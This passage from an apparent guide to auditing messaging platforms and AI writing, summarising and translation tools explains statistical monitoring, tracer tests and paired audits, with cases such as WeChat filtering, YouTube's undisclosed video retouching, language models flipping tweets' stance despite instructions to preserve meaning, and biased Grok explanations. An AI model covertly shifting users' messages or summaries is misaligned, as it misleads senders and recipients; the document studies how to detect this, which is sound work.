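These tests consider each week separately, so they can miss a drift that never produces a remarkable week. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, adds up small deviations instead. Let $y_t$ be the deviation from the baseline average in week $t$, measured in SDs. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the sum is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - k)$$

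The allowance $k$ is usually half the size of the shift the auditor wants to catch quickly. Subtracting it each week keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The sum never falls below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

Suppose that 40% of tenants' messages about landlords normally contain a complaint, with a weekly standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that an AI tool then lowers the underlying share by 0.4 points a week. The readings below are invented and include ordinary random variation. The auditor is watching for a fall, so $y_t$ is positive when the share is below 40%. The example uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

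| Week | Share with a complaint | SDs below baseline | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 45% | −1.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 44% | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 35% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 38% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 40% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 32% | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 39% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 34% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 11 | 38% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 31% | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| 13 | 37% | 0.75 | 4.50 |
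| 14 | 33% | 1.75 | 5.75 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm in week 14. A rule that required a single reading more than three SDs below the baseline, or under 28%, would not have triggered by then. The underlying share wouldn't reach 28% until week 30, although an unusually low reading would probably trigger that rule sooner. The CUSUM was last at zero in week 4, which is a rough estimate of when the fall began.

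If readings suddenly shift by half an SD and stay there, a CUSUM takes an average of 38 readings to detect the change and the three-SD rule takes 155, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The three-SD rule is slightly faster for a shift of three SDs, so quality engineers often run both. Both are slow to detect very small shifts. For a shift of a quarter of an SD, this CUSUM takes about 140 readings on average, or more than two and a half years of weekly checks.

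Factories usually reset the chart after an alarm because someone has stopped the machine and fixed it. A messaging app keeps running, so Gandy and Lau let the chart continue and cap its height. In their example, the data were abnormal from time 20 to time 60. The capped chart signalled from 33 to 66, whereas an uncapped one kept signalling until 86 because it had climbed so high. To monitor many indicators, they convert each chart's current height into a p-value and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Their proof assumes that the indicators are independent and that the auditor knows exactly how each normally behaves, which is unlikely for a real channel.

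### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

A lower threshold catches drifts earlier but raises more false alarms. Standard tables for a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ that watches for movement in both directions show how quickly the false alarms increase:

| Threshold $h$ | Average weeks to detect a shift of half an SD | Average weeks between false alarms on one chart | False alarms a year from 200 charts |
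|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 168 | 62 |
| 5 | 38 | 465 | 22 |
| 6 | 51 | 1,277 | 8 |

Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 saves 24 weeks but produces nearly eight times as many false alarms. Even the highest threshold leaves eight false alarms a year, and controlling the false-discovery rate each week doesn't fully solve the problem. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing has changed and an auditor waits for the first alarm before reporting, every alarm in the report will be false, however long the wait.

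They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. An auditor who accepts a 10% false-discovery rate in monitoring that lasts a year on average would set the limit at 0.1/52 per week. If nothing changed, the first false alarm would then come after at least 520 weeks on average. Their method, unlike Gandy and Lau's, can handle correlated indicators. Stricter guarantees can make detection slower. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of such methods, warns of long delays when a change happens late, because the threshold has risen by then.

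The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the response is to rerun a test on fresh data, a false alarm wastes an afternoon, so a low threshold makes sense. Publicly accusing a company calls for a much higher one. An auditor can set both in advance, using the lower threshold to start a second test and the higher one to decide what to publish. The share of alarms that turn out to be real depends on both the threshold and how common manipulation is.

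Larger samples make the trade-off easier. In the opinion example, surveying 1,000 people each round would give the average a sampling error of about 0.0085, so the first round's shift of 0.016 would be almost two SDs. A CUSUM typically detects a lasting shift of two SDs in about four readings. But a larger sample doesn't reduce changes that affect everyone, such as reactions to a rent increase, so the auditor still needs a comparison group to account for those.

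## Testing whether messages arrive, on time and unchanged

Delivery is the easiest part of a channel to test because it doesn't require measuring anyone's opinions. An auditor sends a tracer message, whose content is known, and checks whether it arrives, when it arrives and whether it has changed.

### How a tracer test works

A single lost tracer proves little, since phones lose signal and servers crash. It needs a partner that differs only in the suspect feature. If the tenants from the earlier example think their app holds back complaints about landlords, the auditor could pair "The landlord has ignored our letter about the broken door" with "The bus company has ignored our letter about the broken door". The test then has five steps:

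1. Write many such pairs in varied wording, so that one odd phrase can't decide the result.
2. Find varied accounts for both ends, including old and new ones in different places, whose owners have agreed to take part.
3. Send both messages of a pair from the same account a few minutes apart, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. An outage is then equally likely to affect either, as is a spam filter that dislikes near-duplicates.
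4. At the receiving end, record the text, the folder it landed in and the time, using synchronised clocks.
5. Compare content, delivery and delay within each pair.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, ran a large test of this kind on AutoMod, a machine-learning filter for live chats on the streaming site Twitch. They set up streams that nobody else could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded what a viewer would see, and a third read Twitch's feed of messages that AutoMod had stopped. In one experiment, they replaced the names of social groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through. AutoMod then blocked all of them, which shows that the slurs triggered the filter. Changing the order of messages made no difference.

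Some messages appeared neither in the chat nor in the feed of blocked messages. Because most of them contained slurs, Shukla and colleagues suspect that an earlier, undocumented filter removed them. More than half of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender disappeared this way. An auditor who relied on AutoMod's own records would have missed these messages.

Twitch also kept banning the bots, probably as a fraud precaution, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Such bans suggest that a platform can tell test accounts from ordinary ones. A dishonest operator could therefore deliver every tracer correctly and still interfere with real users.

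The second message in a pair can be meaningless. Wehe, a tool that checks whether internet providers treat some apps differently, sends recorded traffic from an app and a copy with its bits reversed. According to *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection* (2021), network equipment can recognise the original but not the copy, so a difference in speed suggests that the network is reacting to the content. This works less well for chat messages because a spam filter may flag gibberish.

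Comparing ordinary messages is much less informative than comparing matched ones. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) subscribed 102 test email accounts to candidates' mailing lists before the 2020 US elections. In accounts they left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of emails from right-wing candidates to spam, compared with 8.2% from left-wing candidates. Outlook sent more left-wing emails to spam (95.8%) than right-wing ones (75.4%). But the two sides sent different emails in different quantities, and Gmail marked a larger share as spam in weeks with more emails. Iqbal and colleagues therefore also compared only emails with similar attributes. An auditor who writes the test messages can match them from the start.

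### What 300 successful deliveries show

Suppose the auditor sends 300 complaints about landlords and all of them arrive. If the app drops each one independently with probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When $n$ tracers all succeed, this upper bound is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tracers.

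The smaller test could easily miss rare interference. If the app drops one complaint in a thousand, all 300 tracers will arrive about 74% of the time.

Interference aimed at particular people is even harder to find. If the 300 tracers came from only ten accounts, the auditor has tested only ten senders. Even if those ten were a random sample of tenants, the app could still be targeting up to 26% of tenants by the same 95% standard. If it targets only the organisers of a rent strike, no number of tracers from other accounts will reveal it, so the organisers would have to send some themselves.

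Matched pairs can help show whether failed deliveries depend on a message's topic. Suppose that out of 300 pairs, both messages arrive in 290, only the bus complaint arrives in nine, and only the landlord complaint arrives in one. If the app treated the two topics alike, either message would be equally likely to be the missing one in each of the ten uneven pairs. A split at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, would then happen about 2% of the time. That is suspicious enough to justify testing a new batch, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a policy or a fault. The same question arose over messages blocked on TikTok.

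### Silent filtering on WeChat

In 2016, the research group Citizen Lab tested WeChat, the dominant chat app in China. WeChat used to warn users when it refused to send a message, but Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) reports that it had stopped doing so. Blocked messages never reached the recipient, and neither the sender nor the recipient could tell unless they compared chat logs.

WeChat filtered messages on its servers, so the researchers couldn't extract a list of forbidden words from the app. Instead, they collected 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had censored and sent them between test accounts registered to Chinese, Canadian and US phone numbers. In one-to-one chats, only two keywords failed to arrive in June, both ways of writing the name of the religious group Falun Gong, and by August these got through. In group chats, 174 keywords or keyword combinations triggered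 the filter.

To save time, the researchers pasted a few hundred keywords into one message. If WeChat blocked it, they tested half the list at a time to find the cause. If one keyword out of 400 is responsible, this takes about nine more messages. But 79 of the 174 triggers were combinations of terms. For example, WeChat blocked a message containing "six four" (a reference to the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 4, 1989), "student" and "democracy movement", even when the terms were spread across harmless sentences about a birthday and a book. Each term got through on its own, so testing one term per message would have missed the combination.

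The filter applied to accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, even when their owners were abroad, so someone testing only with Canadian accounts would probably have found nothing. Results also depended on when the test was run, because a combination about a protest that WeChat blocked in August 2016 got through in November. Citizen Lab could find only triggers in its sample. Its later report, *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), describes 2017 tests that also found WeChat blocking images.

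The 2016 tests found keyword rules and no evidence of an AI acting on its own. The same method would work on an AI filter, but the auditor would need to send many paraphrases of each message because the filter might react to meaning as well as particular words.

### Delayed links on Twitter

A channel can also discourage people from reading something by making them wait. X, recently renamed from Twitter, sent every link through its own link-shortening service. In August 2023, a Hacker News user noticed that some links had become slow. The Washington Post then ran tests. Its story, carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *Elon Musk's X* (2023), reported that links to Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky, Substack, Reuters and The New York Times took about five seconds, while most others took a second or less. Hours after the story appeared, X began removing the delays. An auditor should save the evidence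 before publishing because the interference may stop afterward.

Some delays remained a month later, when The Markup (2023) ran a more careful test. Its reporters listed 20 web domains they thought X might slow down and added a random control group from a pool of 1,924. Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took an average of 2,544 milliseconds to redirect, compared with 39 milliseconds for 59 other domains. The timer stopped before the destination page loaded, so slow pages couldn't explain the difference.

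The reporters repeated the measurements every hour for four days from New York, Detroit and Los Angeles, and the delay persisted. A busy hour or a regional fault is therefore unlikely to explain it. Bitly, another link shortener, showed no such delay for the same links.

The measurements were convincing evidence of a delay but couldn't establish its cause, and nobody showed that an AI had chosen the sites. X's owner, Elon Musk, had publicly attacked the affected companies, but the blogger John Gruber, quoted in *Twitter Delays URLs for Certain Sites*, considered spite and an accidental bug equally likely. X confirmed that it had removed the August delay but didn't explain it, according to a Reuters report quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *X apparently added 5-second delay for links to sites Musk doesn’t like* (2023).

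Delays that vary by topic can have causes other than manipulation. In *Human as Real-Time Sensors of Social and Physical Events* (2011), researchers posted tweets containing only the time and a made-up keyword, then measured how long Twitter's data feed took to return them. It took about 30 seconds, compared with about one second for keywords that Twitter was promoting, such as one for the Super Bowl. The researchers suspected that search indexing caused the difference. If an auditor had compared an obscure protest hashtag with the Super Bowl one, the delay would have looked like political suppression. The matched messages should therefore use topics of similar popularity.

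### Retouched videos on YouTube

In 2025, YouTube altered some users' videos without telling them. By June, viewers of Shorts, its short-video format, had noticed faces and hair that looked too neat to be real. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* describes a Reddit post of June 27 that compared screenshots of one video at different resolutions and claimed that AI was adding or removing details. Ynetnews' *YouTube secretly tests AI video retouching without creators’ consent* quotes a post by the musician Rick Beato, who has more than five million subscribers, saying that his hair looked strange in one of his own videos and that he almost seemed to be wearing makeup.

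According to Windows Central's *It just looks wrong*, the guitarist Rhett Shull compared the copies of a Short he had uploaded to both YouTube and Instagram. He looked at small details such as a guitar pickup, the strings above it, the logo and wrinkles on his shirt, and his hair. The YouTube copy looked smoothed, with what he called an "oil painting effect" on his face. He published his findings on August 15. Another creator, Mr. Bravo, runs his videos through an old video recorder to make them grainy and complained that YouTube's processing had obscured the effect.

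On August 20, YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, confirmed an experiment on "select YouTube Shorts". He said it used "traditional machine learning technology" to unblur videos, remove visual noise and improve clarity, with no generative AI or upscaling. He compared it to the processing in a modern smartphone. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* points out that a phone processes a video before its owner sees it, whereas YouTube changed videos that creators had already approved.

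The wording caused a second dispute. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that machine learning is a branch of AI. The Atlantic's *YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'* (2025) noted that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition and that YouTube's description resembled how AI video generators turn noise into a clear picture. The exact technique is still unclear, but YouTube's own account establishes that a machine-learning system altered the videos.

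Ritchie said on August 26 that YouTube was working on an opt-out. YouTube now states on its help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* that it may enhance videos automatically and that creators can turn this off for future uploads but not for existing ones.

Shull's comparison was a good way to spot the problem, but Instagram may process videos too, so a difference between the copies doesn't show which platform caused it. Comparing the YouTube copy with the original file would be better. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) explains that YouTube normally compresses videos and makes versions at different resolutions, so some differences would still be innocent. An auditor could compress the original in the ordinary way and use the result as a control. Compression can blur an ear but shouldn't change its shape. The auditor should also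 download the video through several accounts, since The Atlantic couldn't establish whether all viewers were getting the altered version.

YouTube's AI edits were initially hidden from the people affected. But nobody has shown that they favoured one side of an issue or changed what viewers believed, so the case doesn't establish covert manipulation.

### What cryptographic checks can prove

Comparing copies by eye is slow, and software can check whether they are identical.

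A **hash** is a short fingerprint computed from a file or message. Changing even one comma produces a completely different hash. If the sender reads out the hash over the phone and it matches the one the recipient computes, the two copies are almost certainly identical. But if the hash is sent with the message, anyone who alters the message can replace the hash too. A mismatch doesn't show whether a change matters. Every video that YouTube compresses would fail the check, whether or not YouTube had retouched it.

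A **digital signature** lets the recipient detect a replaced message. The sender's device signs the message with a secret key, and the recipient's device checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact message, provided the recipient has the right public key. Signatures don't reveal missing messages unless the sender also numbers each message. If message 7 follows message 5, the recipient knows that message 6 is missing, but if the channel drops the latest message, the recipient can't tell until another arrives.

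**End-to-end encryption** keeps the keys for reading messages on the users' devices. The company's servers can't decrypt the text, and the recipient's app rejects any message the servers have altered, so a keyword filter on the server, like WeChat's, couldn't work. But the company can usually still see who is writing to whom, so it can delay or drop everything from a particular account. The protection also fails if someone substitutes a false key, which is why some apps let users compare security codes in person.

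**Content credentials** are signed records of where a file came from and how it has changed, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group. A camera or editing program can attach a record of what it did, along with a hash of the file. A successful check shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true or complete. Missing credentials prove little because many files never had any and platforms often remove them. If Shull's video had carried credentials, even ordinary compression would have broken the match, so YouTube would have had to add a new signed record describing its processing.

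### AI that acts on the device

None of these checks detects an AI that changes a message before the sender's device signs or encrypts it, or after the recipient's device has verified and decrypted it. Suppose a tenant types "I refuse to pay the increase", a writing tool changes it to "I'm concerned about the increase", and the tenant taps send. The phone signs and encrypts the softened version, and the recipient's phone might then summarise it as "Neighbour mentions rent". Every cryptographic check passes, but the recipient may never learn that the tenant refused to pay. Content credentials have the same problem if a camera's AI alters a picture before the camera signs it.

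Tracer messages can detect such changes only if they pass through the same software that people use. The bots in the Twitch audit sent messages through a programming interface, which would bypass a phone's keyboard suggestions and summaries. To test those features, someone has to type the tracer into the ordinary app, save the draft before any AI edits it, and record what appears on the recipient's screen, including notifications. Repeating the test with one AI feature switched off at a time can show which feature made the change. Manual testing is much slower than using bots, so the auditor will probably send fewer tracers and get a weaker bound on rare failures. It also shows only that the wording changed, so a paired audit is needed to find out whether a writing tool consistently shifts the meaning in one direction.

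## Testing AI tools that rewrite, summarise or explain messages

In a paired audit, the auditor compares each text given to an AI feature with the feature's output, or compares the outputs for inputs that differ in one respect. The auditor looks for an average shift across many texts, because a tool that softens one tenant's complaint may sharpen the next.

### How to run a paired audit

For a tool that rewrites messages, the audit has four steps:

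1. Collect texts that people wrote without AI, with equal numbers on each side of an issue.
2. Run every text through the tool several times, using a few differently worded requests.
3. Score the stance of each text before and after, for instance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).
4. Subtract the first score from the second and average the differences.

The test texts need to be balanced between the two sides because a tool may make all writing more emphatic. Suppose a tool raises the scores of posts in favour of a rent freeze from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers those of posts against one from 0.3 to 0.2. The tool favours neither side, and with equal numbers of posts for and against, the average shift is zero. But if 80% of the test posts were in favour, the average shift would be +0.06, and the tool would look biased.

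Repeated runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 400 posts, three requests and five runs of each, the auditor has 6,000 outputs, but the 15 versions of any one post resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the earlier correction for communities gives a factor of $1 + 14 \times 0.5 = 8$, so the 6,000 outputs contain only as much information as 750 independent ones. A mixed-effects model allows for this:

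$$y - x = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + u_{\text{text}} + v_{\text{request}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the scores before and after, and $s$ is the side the original took (−½ for against, +½ for in favour). The terms $u$ and $v$ account for effects specific to a particular text or request, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. The average shift is $\beta_0$. If its 95% interval excludes zero, the tool probably has a directional bias on that issue.

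### Nine models that edited posts

The network simulations described earlier relied on an audit of this kind. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models on 13 contested topics. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers asked the models to improve tweets from a research collection and to turn single-sentence arguments from the web into posts. They instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". They used three versions of the request for each text and ran each version five times.

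Five classifiers scored the results. Each converted a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether that embedding was closer to the average for texts in favour or for texts against. The combined score gave more weight to the more accurate classifiers. It matched human labels on 86.6% of the tweets and 90.1% of the sentences, but only 81.6% of the tweets about feminism.

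When Gemma 3 12B improved tweets, it shifted the average opinion significantly on all six topics in that collection, toward "in favour" on five and against atheism on the sixth. The other models behaved similarly, although the bias wasn't statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The Oxford Internet Institute says models tended to favour positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to push against others, including the death penalty.

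This looks left-leaning, but Gemma also shifted tweets in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. One possible explanation is that the models tend to make posts more upbeat. Several of the atheist tweets that Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduce attack religion, so a more cheerful tone could easily weaken their argument.

These averages leave out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, because the post's author would probably reject them. Such reversals were common and mostly went in one direction. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into posts in favour, but only 0.4% went the other way. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. One tweet mocked alarm about melting ice and tagged climate change as a hoax, and a Ministral model returned it with the hashtag "#ClimateAction". Some apparent reversals are probably scoring errors, but including all the reversals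 didn't change the overall pattern.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect a bias they had planted. They told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, with varying strength, and the measured bias moved as expected. On abortion, the shift toward "in favour" weakened and then reversed as the instruction became more conservative. An auditor who plans to report that a tool is unbiased should run this check first, because a method that misses a planted bias would also miss a real one.

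A human editor might also have shifted these texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three models, with five kinds of instruction. The students' revisions changed the meaning relatively little and in varied directions, whereas the AI revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction.

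This happened even when the AI was told to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country wouldn't be ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns a doubt into a plan. However, Abdulhai and colleagues measured the direction of changes in embeddings, and changes that share a direction don't necessarily favour one side of the debate.

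### Why asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute

A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict the bias in its edits, so asking for them is no substitute for testing the edits, although it is much quicker. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement of its beliefs about each topic, then compared the stated opinions with the models' editing bias. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about 17% of the variation in editing bias. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but edited posts against it.

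The opinions a model states also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard political questionnaires and varied only what the asker said about themselves. All six leaned left by default, but across 30,990 responses, the researchers found that such tests partly measure how models adapt their answers to the apparent asker.

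An auditor can still use a model's stated opinions to choose topics for a paired audit, as long as the list also includes some topics on which the model seems neutral.

### The audit of Grok's explanations

An auditor testing a tool that explains posts has to compare how it treats posts from each side of an issue, because the tool returns no edited version to check against the original. To audit X's "Explain this post" feature, Tsirtsis and colleagues took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, all still online and each from a different account. They inserted each post's address into X's published prompt template and sent the prompt five times to Grok, the language model behind the feature. Each answer contained three one-sentence claims, giving 1,170 in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

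Explanations often support the post they explain, and this isn't a bias if it happens equally on both sides. The researchers therefore defined the support bias as a difference:

$$\beta_{\text{sup}} = P(\text{pro-life claim} \mid \text{pro-life post}) - P(\text{pro-choice claim} \mid \text{pro-choice post})$$

Grok's claims supported the post 35% of the time when it was pro-choice and more than half the time when it was pro-life. The estimated support bias was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), meaning Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. It was also slightly more likely to contradict a pro-choice post, by 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08).

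The interval for the support bias is wide because the 1,170 claims concern only 78 posts. Treating every claim as independent would have given an interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.30, which is much too narrow.

### Tracing the bias to one instruction

X's template contained four guidelines for a good answer:

1. Include only context that is relevant and also surprising, informative or entertaining.
2. Avoid stating the obvious.
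3. "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective."
4. Use scientific studies and data, and be critical of sources.

Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the audit four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. They kept the posts, the model and the rest of the prompt the same, so a change in the bias would point to the missing guideline. When they left out the third guideline, neither bias was statistically significant.

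That alone would be weak evidence, because a bias can also stop being statistically significant when the estimate becomes noisier. The researchers therefore estimated the change directly. Including the third guideline raised the support bias by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) and the tendency to contradict pro-choice posts by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). No other guideline significantly increased both.

Removing one guideline at a time can miss the cause of a bias. If two guidelines each produced the same bias on their own, removing either one would change nothing. With four guidelines, an auditor could rule this out by testing all 16 combinations, but 20 guidelines have more than a million combinations, so the auditor would have to remove them in groups.

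The guideline doesn't mention abortion. The bias came from the way this version of Grok applied it, and another model given the same words might behave differently. This makes the bias hard for users to discover, because they couldn't easily have predicted from the published prompt which side it would help. The audit doesn't show whether anyone at X intended the effect, and it covered only one topic, using posts from 2016.

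### Auditing summaries

An auditor can test a summarising tool by changing one detail of a message and comparing the summaries. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) describes tests of the model behind Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications, texts and emails on Apple devices. The non-profit generated 200 news stories and varied the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned ethnicity in 53% of cases when the character was White, 64% when Black and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian.

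AI Forensics also tested deliberately ambiguous messages, including 70,000 in which a pronoun could refer to people in different jobs. Apple's model assigned the pronoun to one person in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In another 900 ambiguous scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for Gemma 3 1B, which is about a third of the size. Apple's higher error rate is evidently not an unavoidable result of using a small model.

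As AppleInsider points out, the researchers designed these texts to be ambiguous. The results show which way the model tends to guess when a text is unclear, but not how often it has to guess with real messages. To estimate that, an auditor would need a random sample of ordinary messages from people who agreed to share them.

When a tool summarises many messages at once, the auditor can give it a balanced set and check whether the summary is balanced too. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) did this with news articles instead of private messages, giving models equal numbers of articles from the left, centre and right in random order. For Llama 3 models, between 50% and 56% of summaries leaned right, compared with the expected third. Smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, but the largest leaned centre-right, so an audit of one model may not apply to a bigger one from the same family. The expected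 third is debatable, however, because a fair summary of all the articles might reasonably end up in the centre every time.

### Auditing translations

Auditors can test translation tools on texts that professionals have already translated. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) took 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches available in 21 languages. Five models translated them in all 420 combinations of source and target language. They then compared the results with the official translations, using two automatic measures.

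Scores for different languages aren't comparable, since a good score for Estonian might be a poor one for English. The researchers therefore ranked the eight party groups separately for each combination, giving the worst-translated group 0 points and the best 7. If the models translated all the groups equally well, each group would average about 3.5. On one measure, the centre-right European People's Party averaged between 5.8 and 6.7, depending on the model, while the left-wing group GUE/NGL averaged less than 1. Large mainstream groups on both sides did well and outsiders did badly, with no steady trend from left to right.

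These rankings exaggerate the gap, because a group that always comes last by a tiny margin still gets 0 points. On the other measure, which runs from 0 to 100, the average scores for one model's translations into English ranged only from 39.8 to 41.6 across the eight groups. Some of the difference may also come from the topics each group discusses, although Lerner and Yvon found that party and topic had independent effects. They recommend confirming the results with human judges before anyone acts on them. A clumsy translation doesn't necessarily change which side a speaker seems to be on, so an auditor would have to score stance separately.

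Translation tools can also make political choices when a request is unclear. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes, using a charged term such as "enemy" or "neighbour" in place of the target language's name. The models generally picked a language without asking for clarification, and across 15,680 responses the choice of term affected what they did. Few people would phrase a request this way, but the experiment shows that one word can alter a nonpolitical translation task.

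### Errors in the scoring

AI judges make large audits affordable, but a judge that identifies one side's arguments more reliably than the other's can report a bias that the tool doesn't have. Suppose half of a tool's claims support the post, whether the post is pro-life or pro-choice. If the judge identifies 90% of the claims supporting pro-life posts but only 70% of those supporting pro-choice posts, it will report support rates of 45% and 35%, a support bias of 0.10.

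As with the complaint classifier, the auditor can fix this by having people label a sample from each side without seeing the judge's answers, then comparing the two sets of labels and correcting the totals. In this example, dividing 45% by 0.9 and 35% by 0.7 gives 50% for both. If the judge also labels neutral claims as supportive, the auditor has to subtract those before dividing.

The judge's instructions need checking too. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 five examples for each label, but one anti-abortion example appears twice, leaving only four different ones. This probably made little difference. A constant error by the judge is unlikely to explain the whole support bias, because the same judge found much less of it when the third guideline was missing. The judge's errors could still explain part of the bias if that guideline led Grok to make the kind of claims the judge tends to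 misread.

Style may also affect the scores that programs assign. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested programs that estimate whether evidence supports a claim. Their estimates changed after a language model polished the claim, even though it had been told to preserve the meaning. A stance classifier could similarly score polished or enthusiastic wording as stronger support. To measure this error, an auditor can have people polish some of the texts without changing their stance. Any change in the scores shows roughly how much of the tool's apparent bias to discount.

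An explanation from the judge doesn't make its verdict reliable. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), human reviewers found that a model's explanations of the bias it had detected in translations were sometimes irrelevant or incoherent.

### Differences from the product people use

Like the Twitch bots, most of these audits bypassed the product that ordinary people use, which adds its own instructions, filters and settings. Some used an application programming interface (API) instead. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers to repeated questions were more consistent.

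That doesn't show how much a political bias would differ between the API and the live product, but it is a good reason to check. The Grok audit used the API, and The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that AI Forensics reached Apple's model through a framework for app developers. An auditor can run a random subset of the texts through the live product. If the results agree, the API is probably good enough for the rest. If they don't, the auditor should rely on the live results.

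**Unpublished prompts** make it harder to copy a feature. Wang and colleagues tried adding publicly circulating system prompts for the three chatbots, but this didn't reliably close the gap between the copies and the live chatbots, and such prompts may be incomplete or out of date. The auditor can still measure a bias in the live feature without the prompt, and can get a clue to its cause by running the same texts through the underlying model with a plain request. If the live feature is much more biased than the model, the operator probably added something that causes the bias. Identifying the exact instruction would usually require the operator's cooperation.

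**Silent updates** can ruin a comparison. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that a model may change while its name stays the same. If an auditor tests the full prompt in March and removes a guideline in April, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for the effect of the guideline. Testing all versions of the prompt at the same time avoids this. Wang and colleagues held every session until all were ready, then sent the questions within seconds of each other. To notice later updates, an auditor can save all the outputs and rerun a fixed set of texts every week.

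### What stance scores miss

A stance score measures only what a summary contains, so it can miss bias in what was left out. Suppose a tenants' chat makes ten points in favour of a landlord's renovation plan and ten against it. The AI summary mentions eight points in favour and four against, each in a neutral sentence. A classifier might score every sentence as balanced, although the summary includes twice as many points for one side. To detect this, the auditor has to list the points in the original and calculate the share of each side's points that the summary kept, which here is 80% of those in favour and 40% of those against.

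*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) looked for such omissions in AI summaries of European Parliament debates. Whether a summary included a speaker's contribution depended on when they spoke, what language they used and which party they belonged to. Claude models in particular covered left-of-centre parties more completely than other parties. Speakers of less widely used languages were represented less well even when the models were given the Parliament's official translations, so machine translation can't fully explain the difference.

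Stance scores can also miss changes in tone. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when language models rewrote personal stories, they used fewer contractions and first-person words and replaced accounts of events with more abstract reflection. A tenant who wrote "I woke up and water was pouring onto my daughter's bed" might get back "The leak caused considerable distress". Both versions complain about the leak, but the second is easier to ignore. An auditor can count first-person words and concrete events before and after editing, separately for each side of a dispute. A tool that makes complaints about landlords abstract but leaves praise for them vivid has a directional bias, even if stance scores don't change.

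## Testing what feeds, search and inboxes show to whom

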